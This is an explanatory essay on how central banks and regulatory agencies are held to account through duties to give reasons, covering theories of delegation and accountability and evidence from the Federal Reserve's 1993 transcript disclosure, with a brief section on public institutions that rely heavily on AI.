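# Central banks and expert agencies as precedents for accountable delegation through reasons

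## Handing power to experts and holding them to account

Every modern democracy gives unelected officials considerable public power. Central banks set interest rates that affect mortgages and business loans, and regulatory agencies write the detailed rules on pollution, medicines or financial markets. In delegation, a legislature or government grants another body the power to make decisions for a stated purpose and within stated limits. The body's mandate is the goal and powers that the law gives it. Most such bodies must also publish reasons for what they do.

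The US Federal Reserve shows how much power a government can delegate to experts. On October 28, 2026, six days before the midterm elections, the twelve voting members of its rate-setting committee kept the benchmark interest rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Ten voted for the decision and two wanted a quarter-point rise, as Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent over the year to September. Inflation had been above the committee's 2 percent goal for close to six years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

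Nobody on the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates is elected. The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster writes in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020) that most citizens are hardly aware of monetary policy, let alone of how an interest rate affects spending, jobs and finally prices. He cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the Federal Reserve's rate cuts industrial production by 4.3 percent over two years, while prices stay the same for those two years and then gradually fall to 6 percent below their former path. Economists dispute the size of these effects. The committee raised its rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years. On that estimate, a voter who wanted to judge the rise by its effect on prices would have to wait until the autumn of 2028. People still call this arrangement democratic, which raises the question of what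 justifies the description.

### Why legislatures delegate

Politicians delegate to experts partly for practical reasons. Van 't Klooster points out that the number of elected officials is limited, and few of them have the training to set monetary policy or the time to acquire it. The same is true of deciding how much of a solvent a factory worker can safely breathe. But these limits don't explain why a legislature would make its experts independent, since a finance minister can consult economists and still make the decision. An explanation of independence has to show why politicians would put a decision outside their own control.

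Economists found such a reason in the problem of credible commitment, which Kydland and Prescott (1977) set out in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A small example, with invented numbers, gives the mechanism. Suppose that unemployment settles at 5 percent whenever inflation turns out as people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point for a while:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

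The government first promises 2 percent inflation. Unions and employers believe it and base their wage agreements on it. Then, with wages fixed and an election coming, the government cuts interest rates. Inflation rises to 4 percent, two points more than the wage agreements allowed for, and unemployment falls to 4 percent in time for the vote.

This works only once, because in the next wage round the unions allow for 4 percent inflation. Unemployment goes back to 5 percent, and the inflation stays. Returning to 2 percent would then push unemployment up to 6 percent, because inflation would be two points lower than expected. Worse, unions and employers who see the temptation coming will not believe the promise in the first place, so the country gets high inflation without even the temporary jobs. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), published when the two economists received the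 award, explains the failure to bring down inflation in the 1970s this way.

An election strengthens the temptation, but the argument holds without one. Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers want what society wants and know what their actions will do. Such policymakers still have a motive to break the promise once everyone else has acted on it. Handing the decision to a central banker is therefore not enough, because a central banker with the government's aims and freedom would face the same temptation. The new decision-maker has to care more about inflation than the government does, or answer to a mandate that puts stable prices first. So the reforms this research influenced, in places including New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area, combined independence with a price-stability objective set in advance.

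Legislatures could also have set a rule that left no one any discretion. In 1964, Milton Friedman urged Congress to make the Federal Reserve increase the money supply at a fixed yearly rate. Such a rule is easy to check, but it cannot be adjusted for an oil shock or a banking crisis. Delegation under a mandate keeps some flexibility, but somebody has to watch how the experts use it.

The commitment argument also applies beyond central banks. The Nobel account gives an example from taxation, in which a government promises a tax cut to firms that invest, then withdraws it once they have built their factories. A regulator that sets prices for privately built power lines protects investors against a similar reversal. For most regulatory agencies, though, expertise and time are probably more important reasons to delegate than commitment.

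### Two kinds of delegated body

A central bank issues a country's public money, meaning cash and the deposits that commercial banks hold with it. It raises or lowers short-term interest rates by lending to those banks and by buying or selling safe assets such as government bonds. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks. At an independent central bank, a committee of unelected officials makes the decisions. According to *Central Banks* (Van ’t Klooster, 2025), these officials usually serve long fixed terms, are often appointed on the bank's own recommendation, and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct. In the United States, the president nominates the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirms them. The other five voting members of the rate-setting committee are heads of regional reserve banks, chosen by those banks' directors with the governors' approval.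 Elected politicians usually have little or no control over a central bank's spending. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from fees and the interest on its bonds, so Congress does not approve an annual budget for it.

A regulatory agency is a public body that uses statutory powers to write and enforce detailed rules in one field. Congress created one such agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, in 1914, and it polices unfair business practices. The president appoints its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them, for staggered seven-year terms (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Other agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, have a single head whom the president can dismiss at will. That difference shrank in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held that presidents may also dismiss the heads of independent agencies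 at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). Congress funds American agencies mostly through the yearly budget, which gives it leverage over them that it lacks over the central bank. Some regulators elsewhere, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, are funded by fees from the firms they oversee.

### How much a mandate settles

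On one view, the legislature makes the political choices when it delegates and leaves experts only the technical ones. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, defends a version of this view in *Unelected Power* (2018), where delegation means giving experts clearly defined instruments to pursue clearly defined goals. If mandates looked like that, holding experts to account would be fairly easy, because one could compare the result with the goal.

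Van 't Klooster thinks they seldom do, and the legal texts support his view. The Bank of Japan's statute sets a goal of "price stability" without defining what rate of inflation counts as stable. US law gives the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but no instruction for when they conflict. The 2 percent figure against which everyone measured the October 2026 decision is the Federal Reserve's own reading of its mandate, and Congress never enacted it. Among the big central banks, only the Bank of England takes its numerical target from the government.

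Two European episodes show how much discretion the goal of stable prices leaves a central bank. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to overshoot its target. It chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that an increase would eliminate 250,000 jobs. When the Bundesbank faced inflationary pressure after German reunification, it refused to let prices rise and brought on a deep recession. Both banks were pursuing stable prices, but they made very different trade-offs between prices and jobs, and it is hard to call either choice merely technical.

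This is why some critics reject the whole arrangement. The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". Van ’t Klooster replies that a ban on delegating political choices would also rule out competition authorities, financial supervisors and environmental commissions. He thinks the elected government must be able to justify the grant of power by weighing the control it loses against the better policy it gets. He does not think today's central banks pass this test. Since the crisis of 2007 and 2008 they have lent trillions and bought many new kinds of asset under mandates that hardly changed, and he doubts that their staff have any special competence for the new tasks. Even where delegation is wise, Samuelson's worry about a body that answers only to its own discretion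 remains.

### What it means to hold a body to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians often use "accountable" loosely, as a term of approval, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability is present.

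The forum does not have to be the body that delegated the power. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants or independent bodies, while political accountability runs back up the same chain. Courts are outside this chain of delegation, but they can still demand an explanation from an agency and judge it against the law. The obligation to explain can also be informal, as at a press conference. After Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, gave the committee's reasons on October 28, he took questions from reporters, who could probe the reasons and write that they were poor but could do little to him beyond creating bad publicity.

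Scholars have disagreed about that last point. Some would say that explaining, questioning and judging already amount to accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of consequences, because without it an account is only information that the actor has chosen to share. He does not require that consequences be imposed regularly, and he counts many things as consequences, including fines, a vetoed decision, a minister's resignation, or a ruined reputation, such as that of the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who finds maladministration often cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on the findings.

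Accountability has two parts, answerability and sanctions. Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify decisions, apart from any consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word similarly, for the reason-giving step that comes before debate and consequences. A sanction is a consequence that an overseer can impose, such as annulling a decision, dismissing an official or changing the mandate. A body can be thoroughly answerable yet face hardly any sanctions, while an official whom a ruler can dismiss may never have to explain anything. Some people emphasize sanctions almost exclusively. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the June 2026 case on agency heads that the president must be able to remove them: "Then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President", as quoted by Ballotpedia.

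Officials may prepare to explain their work to the public even if nobody ends up checking it. Bovens mentions the Dutch and British school inspectors, who put their reports on individual schools online. He saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. He offers this as an aside, not as a measured effect, so it is only weak evidence.

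Accountability requires a forum that can ask questions in response to what a body discloses. People often equate accountability with transparency, but publishing a document makes a body more transparent even if no one in particular is responsible for examining it. Open records help a forum hold the body to account, but they cannot replace the forum.

A legislature controls an agency in advance when it writes the mandate, caps the budget or forbids a practice, and none of this requires the agency to justify anything. Accountability comes afterwards, when the agency must defend what it did. In practice the two overlap, because officials who expect hard questions change their plans beforehand. Denmark's parliament goes further and makes ministers defend their negotiating positions before they leave for Brussels.

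Bovens distinguishes accountability from responsiveness to what people want, and the commitment argument gives another reason to do so. If a legislature creates a central bank so that someone will raise interest rates even when voters object, public displeasure at a rise doesn't show that the bank has departed from its mandate. A popular bank that left inflation unchecked might deserve more criticism than one that angered voters by raising rates.

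### Institutions that rely heavily on AI

All these arrangements developed around human experts. An AI-heavy institution is a public body in which AI systems do much of the analysis, drafting or deciding. A tax office does not qualify just because its clerks use a chatbot to tidy their letters. A regulator would qualify if AI systems estimated the effects of a proposed rule, wrote the text and drafted the replies to objections, even if a human commissioner signed the result. The boundary is not sharp, and a body could become AI-heavy gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

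The institution must still account for its decisions. Public bodies already have what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many officials have contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. One common remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account, which is possible whether people or software did the work.

Central banks and regulatory agencies already have to give public reasons for what they do. The question is whether similar duties could keep institutions that rely heavily on AI under democratic direction, meaning that citizens and their representatives can set an institution's goals, notice when it departs from them and correct it.

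## What a duty to give reasons is for

A duty to give reasons is a legal or customary requirement to publicly state the grounds for a decision. Public bodies do several other things that are easily mistaken for giving reasons, and an invented case helps to tell them apart. An agency bans a pesticide that farmers use on oilseed rape, under a law that lets it withdraw any product that does unacceptable harm to the environment. The agency writes in its decision that the chemical disorients honeybees at the doses farmers use, that no limit on dose or season would prevent this, and that the damage to pollination outweighs the growers' losses.

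The agency gives these reasons in public, to people who may disagree, as grounds for thinking the ban is right under the law. A grower can accept the finding about bees and still dispute how the agency weighed it, or ask why nobody considered a rule that farmers spray only at night.

A historian might later explain what caused the same ban. Perhaps a newspaper had campaigned about dying bees and the agency's director wanted the campaign to stop. This could be true without showing whether the ban was justified. The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld, in *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, argues that the reasons American courts review are justifications for what an agency did, not its motivations. On his view, an agency may take political pressure into account, although a court may not. But if the director never believed the bee studies, the stated reason is a pretext,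 meaning a reason the agency did not act on.

Disclosing data is also different from giving reasons. The agency could put all its field trials online without indicating which of them persuaded it, or how many lost bees it considers too many. *The Duty to Give Reasons in the European Legal Area* (2016) treats freedom of information as a separate safeguard against secretive administration. Consultation is separate too, since the agency could ask growers and beekeepers for their views before it decides and never explain its decision, or fully explain a ban without having consulted anyone. Growers could plan around a promise to review the ban in three years, but the promise would not justify the ban.

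### What the duty is supposed to achieve

Some argue that the duty disciplines the person who decides. American appeal judges sometimes find that a tentative ruling "won't write", because the argument fails when they try to write it down. Karl Roemer, an advocate general who advised the European Court of Justice, argued in 1963 that having to state reasons forced officials to consider carefully the conditions that had led to their decision. The legal scholar Joana Mendes, in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, notes that the European courts have developed this function much less than the duty's other functions. She thinks they had good grounds to hold back, because judges who policed how officials deliberate would intrude on the executive's work.

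Reasons also let other people review the decision. Jerry Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, points out that officials have an obvious motive to explain themselves to superiors, legislators and judges, who can make life unpleasant for them, and to colleagues in other agencies whose help they need. A grower has no such power over the agency. One explanation for why she still gets reasons is that legislators and judges cannot watch every decision, but they can rely on her to look for mistakes and complain, because she has a strong interest in doing so.

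A third function of giving reasons is to constrain later decisions. Frederick Schauer observed in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The ban covers one chemical on one crop, but the reason for it applies to any chemical that disorients bees at the doses farmers use and that no workable restriction would make safe. If a well-connected domestic firm makes a second product that fits that description, the agency must ban that one too, point to a relevant difference, or publicly give up the principle. Schauer called this a "prima facie commitment", one that holds unless there is good cause to depart from it. Glen Staszewski adds in *Reason-Giving and Accountability* (2009) that such commitments can build up into something like common-law precedents. How much they constrain an agency depends on how it words its reasons. An agency that bans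 a product "in view of all the circumstances" has committed itself to almost nothing, and officials who want to keep their freedom have a motive to write that way.

The last claim is that officials owe people a justification whether or not it does any good. Delsignore and Ramajoli (2021) write in *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy* that reasons allow individuals to accept the administration's point of view. That is a claim about effects, which a survey could test. The stronger claim is that the agency owes the grower an explanation even if she reads it and remains furious.

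The early history of the European Union suggests that the duty to give reasons was meant to do more than help courts. When six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, none had a general duty to give reasons in its own law, yet they imposed one on the High Authority, the body that ran the common market in coal and steel independently of their governments. The French jurist Paul Reuter wrote in 1953 that the treaty was intended to make this market a "glass house". As Mendes notes, the duty covered even the High Authority's opinions, which no court could review. The High Authority itself narrowed the duty in 1960 to match the newer treaty of the European Economic Community.

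### Reasoned administration as a form of democracy

Most lawyers defend the duty to give reasons as a means to something else, such as a fair hearing or effective court review. Mashaw thinks this understates its value. He argues from five premises that administration through reasons is itself a way of governing democratically.

1. Elections give voters little control over what administrators decide. Even with Congress and the president overseeing them, American officials keep so much discretion that nobody can realistically describe their choices as the people's will.
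2. Administrators' claim to decide therefore comes mainly from knowledge. Mashaw takes this from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that bureaucracies draw their legitimacy from the promise to use power on the basis of what they know.
3. The only evidence that officials have used their knowledge is the explanation they give.
4. In a democracy the individual is the basic unit of value. People can recognise a decision they dislike as legitimate only if it makes sense as a plausible attempt to serve a common purpose.
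5. An official who exercises power without reasons treats people as objects, which is incompatible with self-government.

Mashaw concludes that theories of democracy based on the will of the electorate are of no help when unelected officials make collective decisions. In his view, either there is another kind of democratic government, based on public reasons, or all such decisions are undemocratic. His later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), presents reasoned administration as truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures.

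The argument affects who should receive reasons. A beekeeper might ask the agency to enforce the ban against a neighbouring farm and be refused. American law generally gives her no hearing or court review, and because it treats the right to reasons as dependent on those procedures, it gives her no right to reasons either. If Mashaw is correct, she has a claim to an explanation even without a hearing or review.

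The third premise is too strong. There is other evidence of expertise, since rival scientists can reanalyse the trials and researchers can count the bees some years later. A skilled drafter can also write a learned justification for a decision that officials made for different reasons. Stated reasons are good evidence of knowledge mainly when a competent critic has tried and failed to find fault with them.

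History also poses a difficulty for Mashaw's conclusion. He notes that common-law countries other than Australia had no general requirement of reasons until late in the twentieth century. According to Cane's *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power* (2015), American law still imposes stronger duties on administrators than English or Australian law does. Yet few people would infer that Britain in 1960 was not a democracy, or that Australia is less of one than the United States. Mashaw can answer that he describes a goal towards which democracies are still working, as well as a right. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens his conclusion from the claim that a government cannot be democratic without giving reasons to the claim that giving reasons makes it more democratic.

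The premises also don't show that giving reasons is enough for self-government. An unelected colonial governor could publish excellent reasons for every decree, and the colony's inhabitants would still not govern themselves. Mashaw writes about agencies in countries where an elected legislature can rewrite the statute, and his argument seems to depend on the legislature having that power.

Even if Mashaw's ambitious defence based on democracy failed, much the same duty could rest on the rule of law. Kevin Stack (2015) makes this argument in *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, where he treats the rule of law as a separate ideal from democracy. Legislatures pass broad and vague statutes, so the law that binds people comes largely from agencies. If law must come with a justification, most of the burden of providing it falls on agencies.

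### Accountability without an election

Staszewski begins by arguing that voters can do little about particular decisions. A grower who hates the pesticide ban has only one vote to express a view on the ban, taxes, schools and everything else. In American presidential elections, many people vote on the state of the economy, over which a president has only modest control in the short run. In elections to the House of Representatives, many vote for the incumbent because they recognise the name. Staszewski thinks elections still have value because they allow a peaceful change of government and give some protection against abuse, but he thinks it is a fiction that they make officials answer for specific policies.

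His alternative is deliberative accountability. Officials must justify each decision with reasons that concern the public good and that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept. "It will help my cousin's seed company" fails this test. A grower could reasonably accept an argument about pollination and harvests, even if she would have weighed the two differently. This kind of accountability can begin when officials first consider a policy, without waiting for an election, and continue for as long as anyone wants to challenge it. It also covers people with no vote, such as foreigners and future generations.

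An obvious objection is that officials will lie about their reasons. The agency might ban the pesticide to please a company that sells a substitute, but cite harm to bees. Staszewski accepts that this happens, but he thinks it more productive to debate whether a policy is justified than to investigate motives, and he expects insincere arguments to be easier to attack. He may be right about clumsy arguments, but an agency with good scientists and good lawyers can probably find a respectable argument for either side of a close question. Its insincerity would not make that argument easier to attack.

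Staszewski also has to explain why giving reasons counts as accountability if nobody loses office. Much of what he describes is only answerability by Bovens's definition. Staszewski argues that dismissal at an election is one sanction among several. Having to give reasons makes officials discipline themselves, and stated reasons expose them to better-informed criticism, lawsuits and later reversal by other officials. Most of these consequences depend on somebody outside the agency having the power and the will to act. Many citizens will never read the reasons, but Staszewski thinks it is enough that people with sufficiently varied views can examine and contest them.

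### Empty ritual or government by judges

Critics of the duty worry about two opposite failures. Officials may treat it as a formality and give reasons that would fit any decision, or judges may use it to decide policy themselves.

Mashaw himself describes how a duty to give reasons can lead judges to decide policy. American judges are not supposed to strike down a rule because they think it unwise, but they may return it to the agency because the explanation is inadequate. A judge who dislikes a rule can nearly always find something else the agency should have explained. Mashaw calls the demand for reasons a procedural version of a demand for reasonableness that judges could not legitimately make directly. He adds that repeated demands can seriously impede regulation. European judges face the same temptation, which Mendes describes as "substantive review in disguise". They have tried to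 avoid it by holding that a statement of reasons need not cover every relevant point of fact and law.

In a paper on how agencies make rules, the American legal scholar Sidney Shapiro suggests that judges apply a "pass-fail" test, asking only whether the agency has a satisfactory explanation. Judges would then have less room to send back a tolerable explanation in the hope of a better one, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as satisfactory.

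Giving reasons is more likely to become a ritual when the standard those reasons must meet is low. *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, based on fieldwork in a French administrative court that hears immigration cases, reports that the reasons given there often fall short of the democratic ideal. This is only indirect evidence about agencies. But judges are practised at justifying decisions, and if they struggle to meet the ideal, a busy agency such as a pesticide office may not do better.

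How strictly to enforce the duty depends partly on what one thinks democracy requires. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote in 1982 that "The administrative law of this decade is the political theory of the last." Jud Mathews's *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law* (2016) traces several ways American administrative law has borrowed from political theory. Pluralists, who see politics as competition between interest groups, influenced the design of agency procedures after the Second World War. Civic republicans, who see politics as a search for the common good through discussion, offer a justification for demanding exhaustive reasons. Presidentialists hold that agencies are democratic because an elected president directs them. The Chief Justice reasoned similarly in the June 2026 case on agency heads.

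For a presidentialist, the pesticide ban is legitimate if the president could have stopped it, and the agency's reasons matter much less. In *Beyond Accountability* (2003), Lisa Bressman described this position as an attempt to make agency policy follow "the one person who speaks for the entire nation". In her view, it does not address arbitrariness, because an agency can obey an elected president and still treat people arbitrarily. Staszewski would add that we cannot learn what voters think about oilseed rape from a presidential election.

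Mathews wants a less demanding standard. He thinks the usual theories ask more of citizens and officials than either can deliver, and that courts trying to enforce them can stop agencies from acting on real problems. In his view, judges reviewing an agency should chiefly prevent domination, meaning abusive or arbitrary interference with people's basic interests. In most cases they would ask only whether the decision was reasonable, and the agency could rely on a wider range of reasons than it can now. The agency would face a heavier burden when the result is so bad for some group that officials may have ignored that group altogether. A short explanation would do for a ban that costs every grower a little, but if the ban ruins farmers in the only valley where a crop cannot grow without the chemical, the agency would have to show that it took them seriously. Mathews would apply the same approach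 when an agency fails to act, for example if it left the product on sale while farm workers fell ill.

This would concentrate effort where a bad decision does the most harm, and American courts may already do something like it. In a 2015 guide that Mathews quotes, Bressman and Staszewski write that judges typically scrutinise high-stakes rules rigorously and routine cases much more leniently. But judges would still have to decide which losses are serious enough to trigger the heavier burden, so the approach narrows their discretion without removing it.

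Those who defend a broad duty also reply that giving reasons is little burden. In 1972 Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in a case about a college teacher who had lost his job, wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." That is persuasive for a decision about one teacher, but less so for a rule that affects thousands of farms, where the agency must anticipate every argument that a well-funded opponent might later bring to court.

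The other reply is that courts need not be the only enforcers. Mashaw points to ombudsmen, audit offices and codes of conduct. The European code of good administrative behaviour, for instance, lets officials send a standard explanation when a decision affects many people in the same way, but they must then give an individual one to anyone who asks. Such enforcement gives judges no extra power over policy, but it may not stop officials from writing empty reasons, since ombudsmen can seldom impose sanctions.

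### What would show that the duty works

Whether officials behave differently when they have to explain themselves is an empirical question. Jed Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, notes that sceptics have long doubted that they do, and that surprisingly little research has tested it. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe a similar gap in research on judges. Earlier studies had examined whether giving reasons made judges less prone to bias, but none had tested whether it made them less inclined to depart from formal legal rules. If the duty to give reasons works, it should have observable effects on what public bodies decide, which mistakes come to light, and which policies they or their overseers abandon.

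Changed decisions are the hardest effect to observe. When an official drops a plan because she cannot think how to defend it, usually nobody outside the office hears of it. Experiments can test for this effect by asking some people to give reasons and others only to decide. Stiglitz ran a series of such studies for his book *The Reasoning State*. Stack reports in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test* that requiring reasons brought decisions closer to what the law demanded, particularly when participants knew that someone would review their reasons. This is direct evidence for the disciplining effect, and it suggests that much of the effect depends on expecting a reader. But an experiment cannot reproduce an agency with a legal department and a minister pressing for a decision. Outside the laboratory, one could compare an agency's early drafts with its final decisions, or similar decisions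 before and after a duty came into force.

A duty to give reasons makes errors easier to trace. Suppose the agency writes that growers' only alternative to the pesticide is worse for bees, and a farmers' association shows that growers across the border have used a harmless seed treatment for years. Because the agency stated its reason, the association had a specific claim to refute. For the duty to deserve the credit, the raw trial data should not have been enough to reveal the error, and the agency or its overseer should have acknowledged it.

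The duty to give reasons deserves credit for a reversal when a body abandons a policy because the reasons for it no longer hold up, or when an overseer overturns it on that ground. If a new government lifts a pesticide ban because it promised growers it would, the election explains the change. The duty deserves less credit if the agency issues the identical ban a year later with a longer justification, although the second justification might at least be sound. The number of new decisions also matters, because an agency that had stopped banning pesticides, since each ban took its scientists six years to defend, would have no reversals.

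## Published minutes, votes and transcripts of central banks

The US Federal Reserve gives researchers a rare chance to see how officials deliberate. For more than fifteen years, its staff kept almost word-for-word records of meetings whose participants believed no such records survived. From late 1993, many of the same people kept meeting, knowing that anyone would eventually be able to read what they said.

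### What the three central banks publish

Central banks publish several kinds of record of a rate decision. In a post-meeting statement, the committee announces the decision and gives its collective grounds in a few paragraphs. Minutes are a written summary of the discussion, with or without the names of the people who held each view. Attributed votes show which way each member voted, and a transcript is a verbatim record. In late 2026 the Fed, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) had these practices:

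| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Last day of the meeting | Day after the meeting ends | Last day of the meeting, followed by a press conference |
| Attributed votes | With the statement | With the statement | None |
| Minutes | Three weeks later, mostly without names | With the statement, including an explanation from each member | A summary about four weeks later, without saying who argued what |
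| Transcript | After five years | After eight years, for the final day only | None |

Publication delays affect who can use each record. After the Fed's decision of October 28, 2026, reporters had the statement and the votes the same afternoon, and the minutes followed in November. The transcript will stay closed until at least the autumn of 2031, after Kevin Warsh's four-year term as chair ends. Congress can question him about the statement and the minutes, but the transcript will mostly serve historians. Warsh has cut the statement from 341 words to 132, as Rugaber reported in *Warsh's gamble* (2026). From 2028 the committee will vote on rates at only six meetings a year, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026).

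The Bank of England has moved the other way. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, reviewed its forecasting and communication. The Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, announced changes in response in an October speech, *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* (2025). Reuters reported that one of them would give each of the nine committee members space in the minutes to explain their position. The Bank published the first minutes in the new form, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), on November 6, after a 5–4 vote. Members were still publishing individual explanations in June 2026, when Reuters (2026) printed extracts after a 7–2 vote.

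A parliamentary committee can now ask each member of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) about the reasons they personally gave, which partly solves the problem of many hands. But readers may find it harder to tell what the MPC as a whole thinks. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complains in Central Banking's *BoE’s MPC statements not sufficiently ‘collective’, says Bean* of an "excessive and potentially confusing emphasis on individual views".

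The ECB discloses the least. Until 2015 it explained its decisions mainly at press conferences, and it still doesn't reveal how individuals voted. The governors of the euro area's national central banks sit on its council, and defenders of anonymity usually argue that it protects these governors from pressure at home. But it also prevents outsiders from holding a particular governor to account for a vote. Hansen, McMahon and Prat note in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), a paper on the Fed's rate-setting committee, that the ECB planned to keep the full minutes of its earlier meetings closed for 30 years.

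### Discipline and conformity

Economic theory predicts two opposite effects when a committee has to publish its deliberations. Members prepare better because outsiders can see who did the work (discipline), but they also stop disagreeing or exploring half-formed ideas because outsiders can see who was wrong (conformity). Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, warned Congress in 1993 that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

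Both effects come from members' concern for their reputations. Financial markets can learn little about the next rate decision from a transcript published five years after a meeting, but the transcript can affect a member's later career or how other economists regard her.

The economist Bengt Holmström showed why this concern should make people work harder, and why it should affect newcomers most. Outsiders judge a member's ability by combining what they already know with what they newly observe. In a simple version of his model, the weight they put on a new observation is:

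weight = precision of the new observation ÷ (precision of existing knowledge + precision of the new observation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing transcripts raises the precision of each new observation from 0.5 to 1. If outsiders' existing knowledge of a newcomer has a precision of 1, the weight they put on her next performance rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If their knowledge of a veteran has a precision of 20, the weight rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. The newcomer therefore has much more to gain from arriving well prepared.

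Conformity should also be stronger among newcomers. People who are unsure of their ability have a reason to follow the group, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, observed that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". In theory, people who are confident of their ability may instead exaggerate their differences to look clever, but this is less likely among newcomers.

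### The transcripts nobody knew about

From the mid-1970s, Fed staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first they typed an almost verbatim transcript and kept a copy in the archives.

In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry that a secretive Fed was leaking sensitive information to the markets, pressed it to be more open. Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned of the archived transcripts of their meetings during a conference call on October 15. Greenspan was at first evasive when the House Banking Committee asked about the transcripts, but the Fed soon agreed to publish the old ones with a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to new meetings in February 1995, though FOMC members had good reason to expect this from November 1993.

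This was close to an experiment for researchers, because the committee had not chosen openness in response to a change in how it debated, and the news surprised nearly everyone present. Hansen and colleagues compared what members said in the four years before November 1993 with what they said in the four years after, concentrating on the 19 who were serving when the news broke.

The meetings had two main parts, and the theory predicts different effects in each. Discipline should appear in the economic discussion, where members drew on weeks of preparation to describe the state of the economy and Greenspan said little. Members had more opportunity to conform in the policy discussion, where Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate and the others responded.

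### Turning speech into measurements

Some of the measures were counts of the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's contribution. Others measured content using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced 40 such groups, or topics, without instructions about what to look for. One consisted largely of words about inflation and another of words about trade.

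The method then estimates how much of a member's speech belongs to each topic. The probability that any given word in the speech is "price", for instance, is the average of its probabilities within each topic, weighted by the topics' shares of the speech. If a member devoted 60 percent of her remarks to a topic in which "price" makes up 5 percent of the words, and 40 percent to one in which it makes up 1 percent, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 3.4 percent. The computer works backwards from the words to find the most plausible topics and shares.

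Hansen and colleagues used these shares to calculate how narrow each contribution was and how closely it resembled the committee's average. The economist Ellen Meade had already recorded, from the 1989 to 1997 transcripts, who disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. Hansen and colleagues used her records to find which topics tended to accompany disagreement, and estimated from those topics how likely each member was to agree with him at each meeting.

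### What changed after 1993

On average, the policy discussion became less of a conversation. Members spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They used 45 percent more numbers in the policy discussion and 53 percent more in the economic discussion.

These averages are not good evidence about transparency, because the economy had also changed, the Clinton administration was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds, and Fed staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. The study's main evidence is therefore a second comparison, between newer and more experienced members. A recession or a change in editing should affect both groups, but concern for reputation should affect the newer members more.

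The table gives their estimates of how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of remarks on data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
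| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Concentration on few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +6% |
| Probability of agreeing with Greenspan | – | +3.5% |

The results fit both predictions. Newcomers brought more data and raised topics their colleagues did not when they could prepare. When they had to respond to Greenspan, they asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and became slightly more likely to agree with him.

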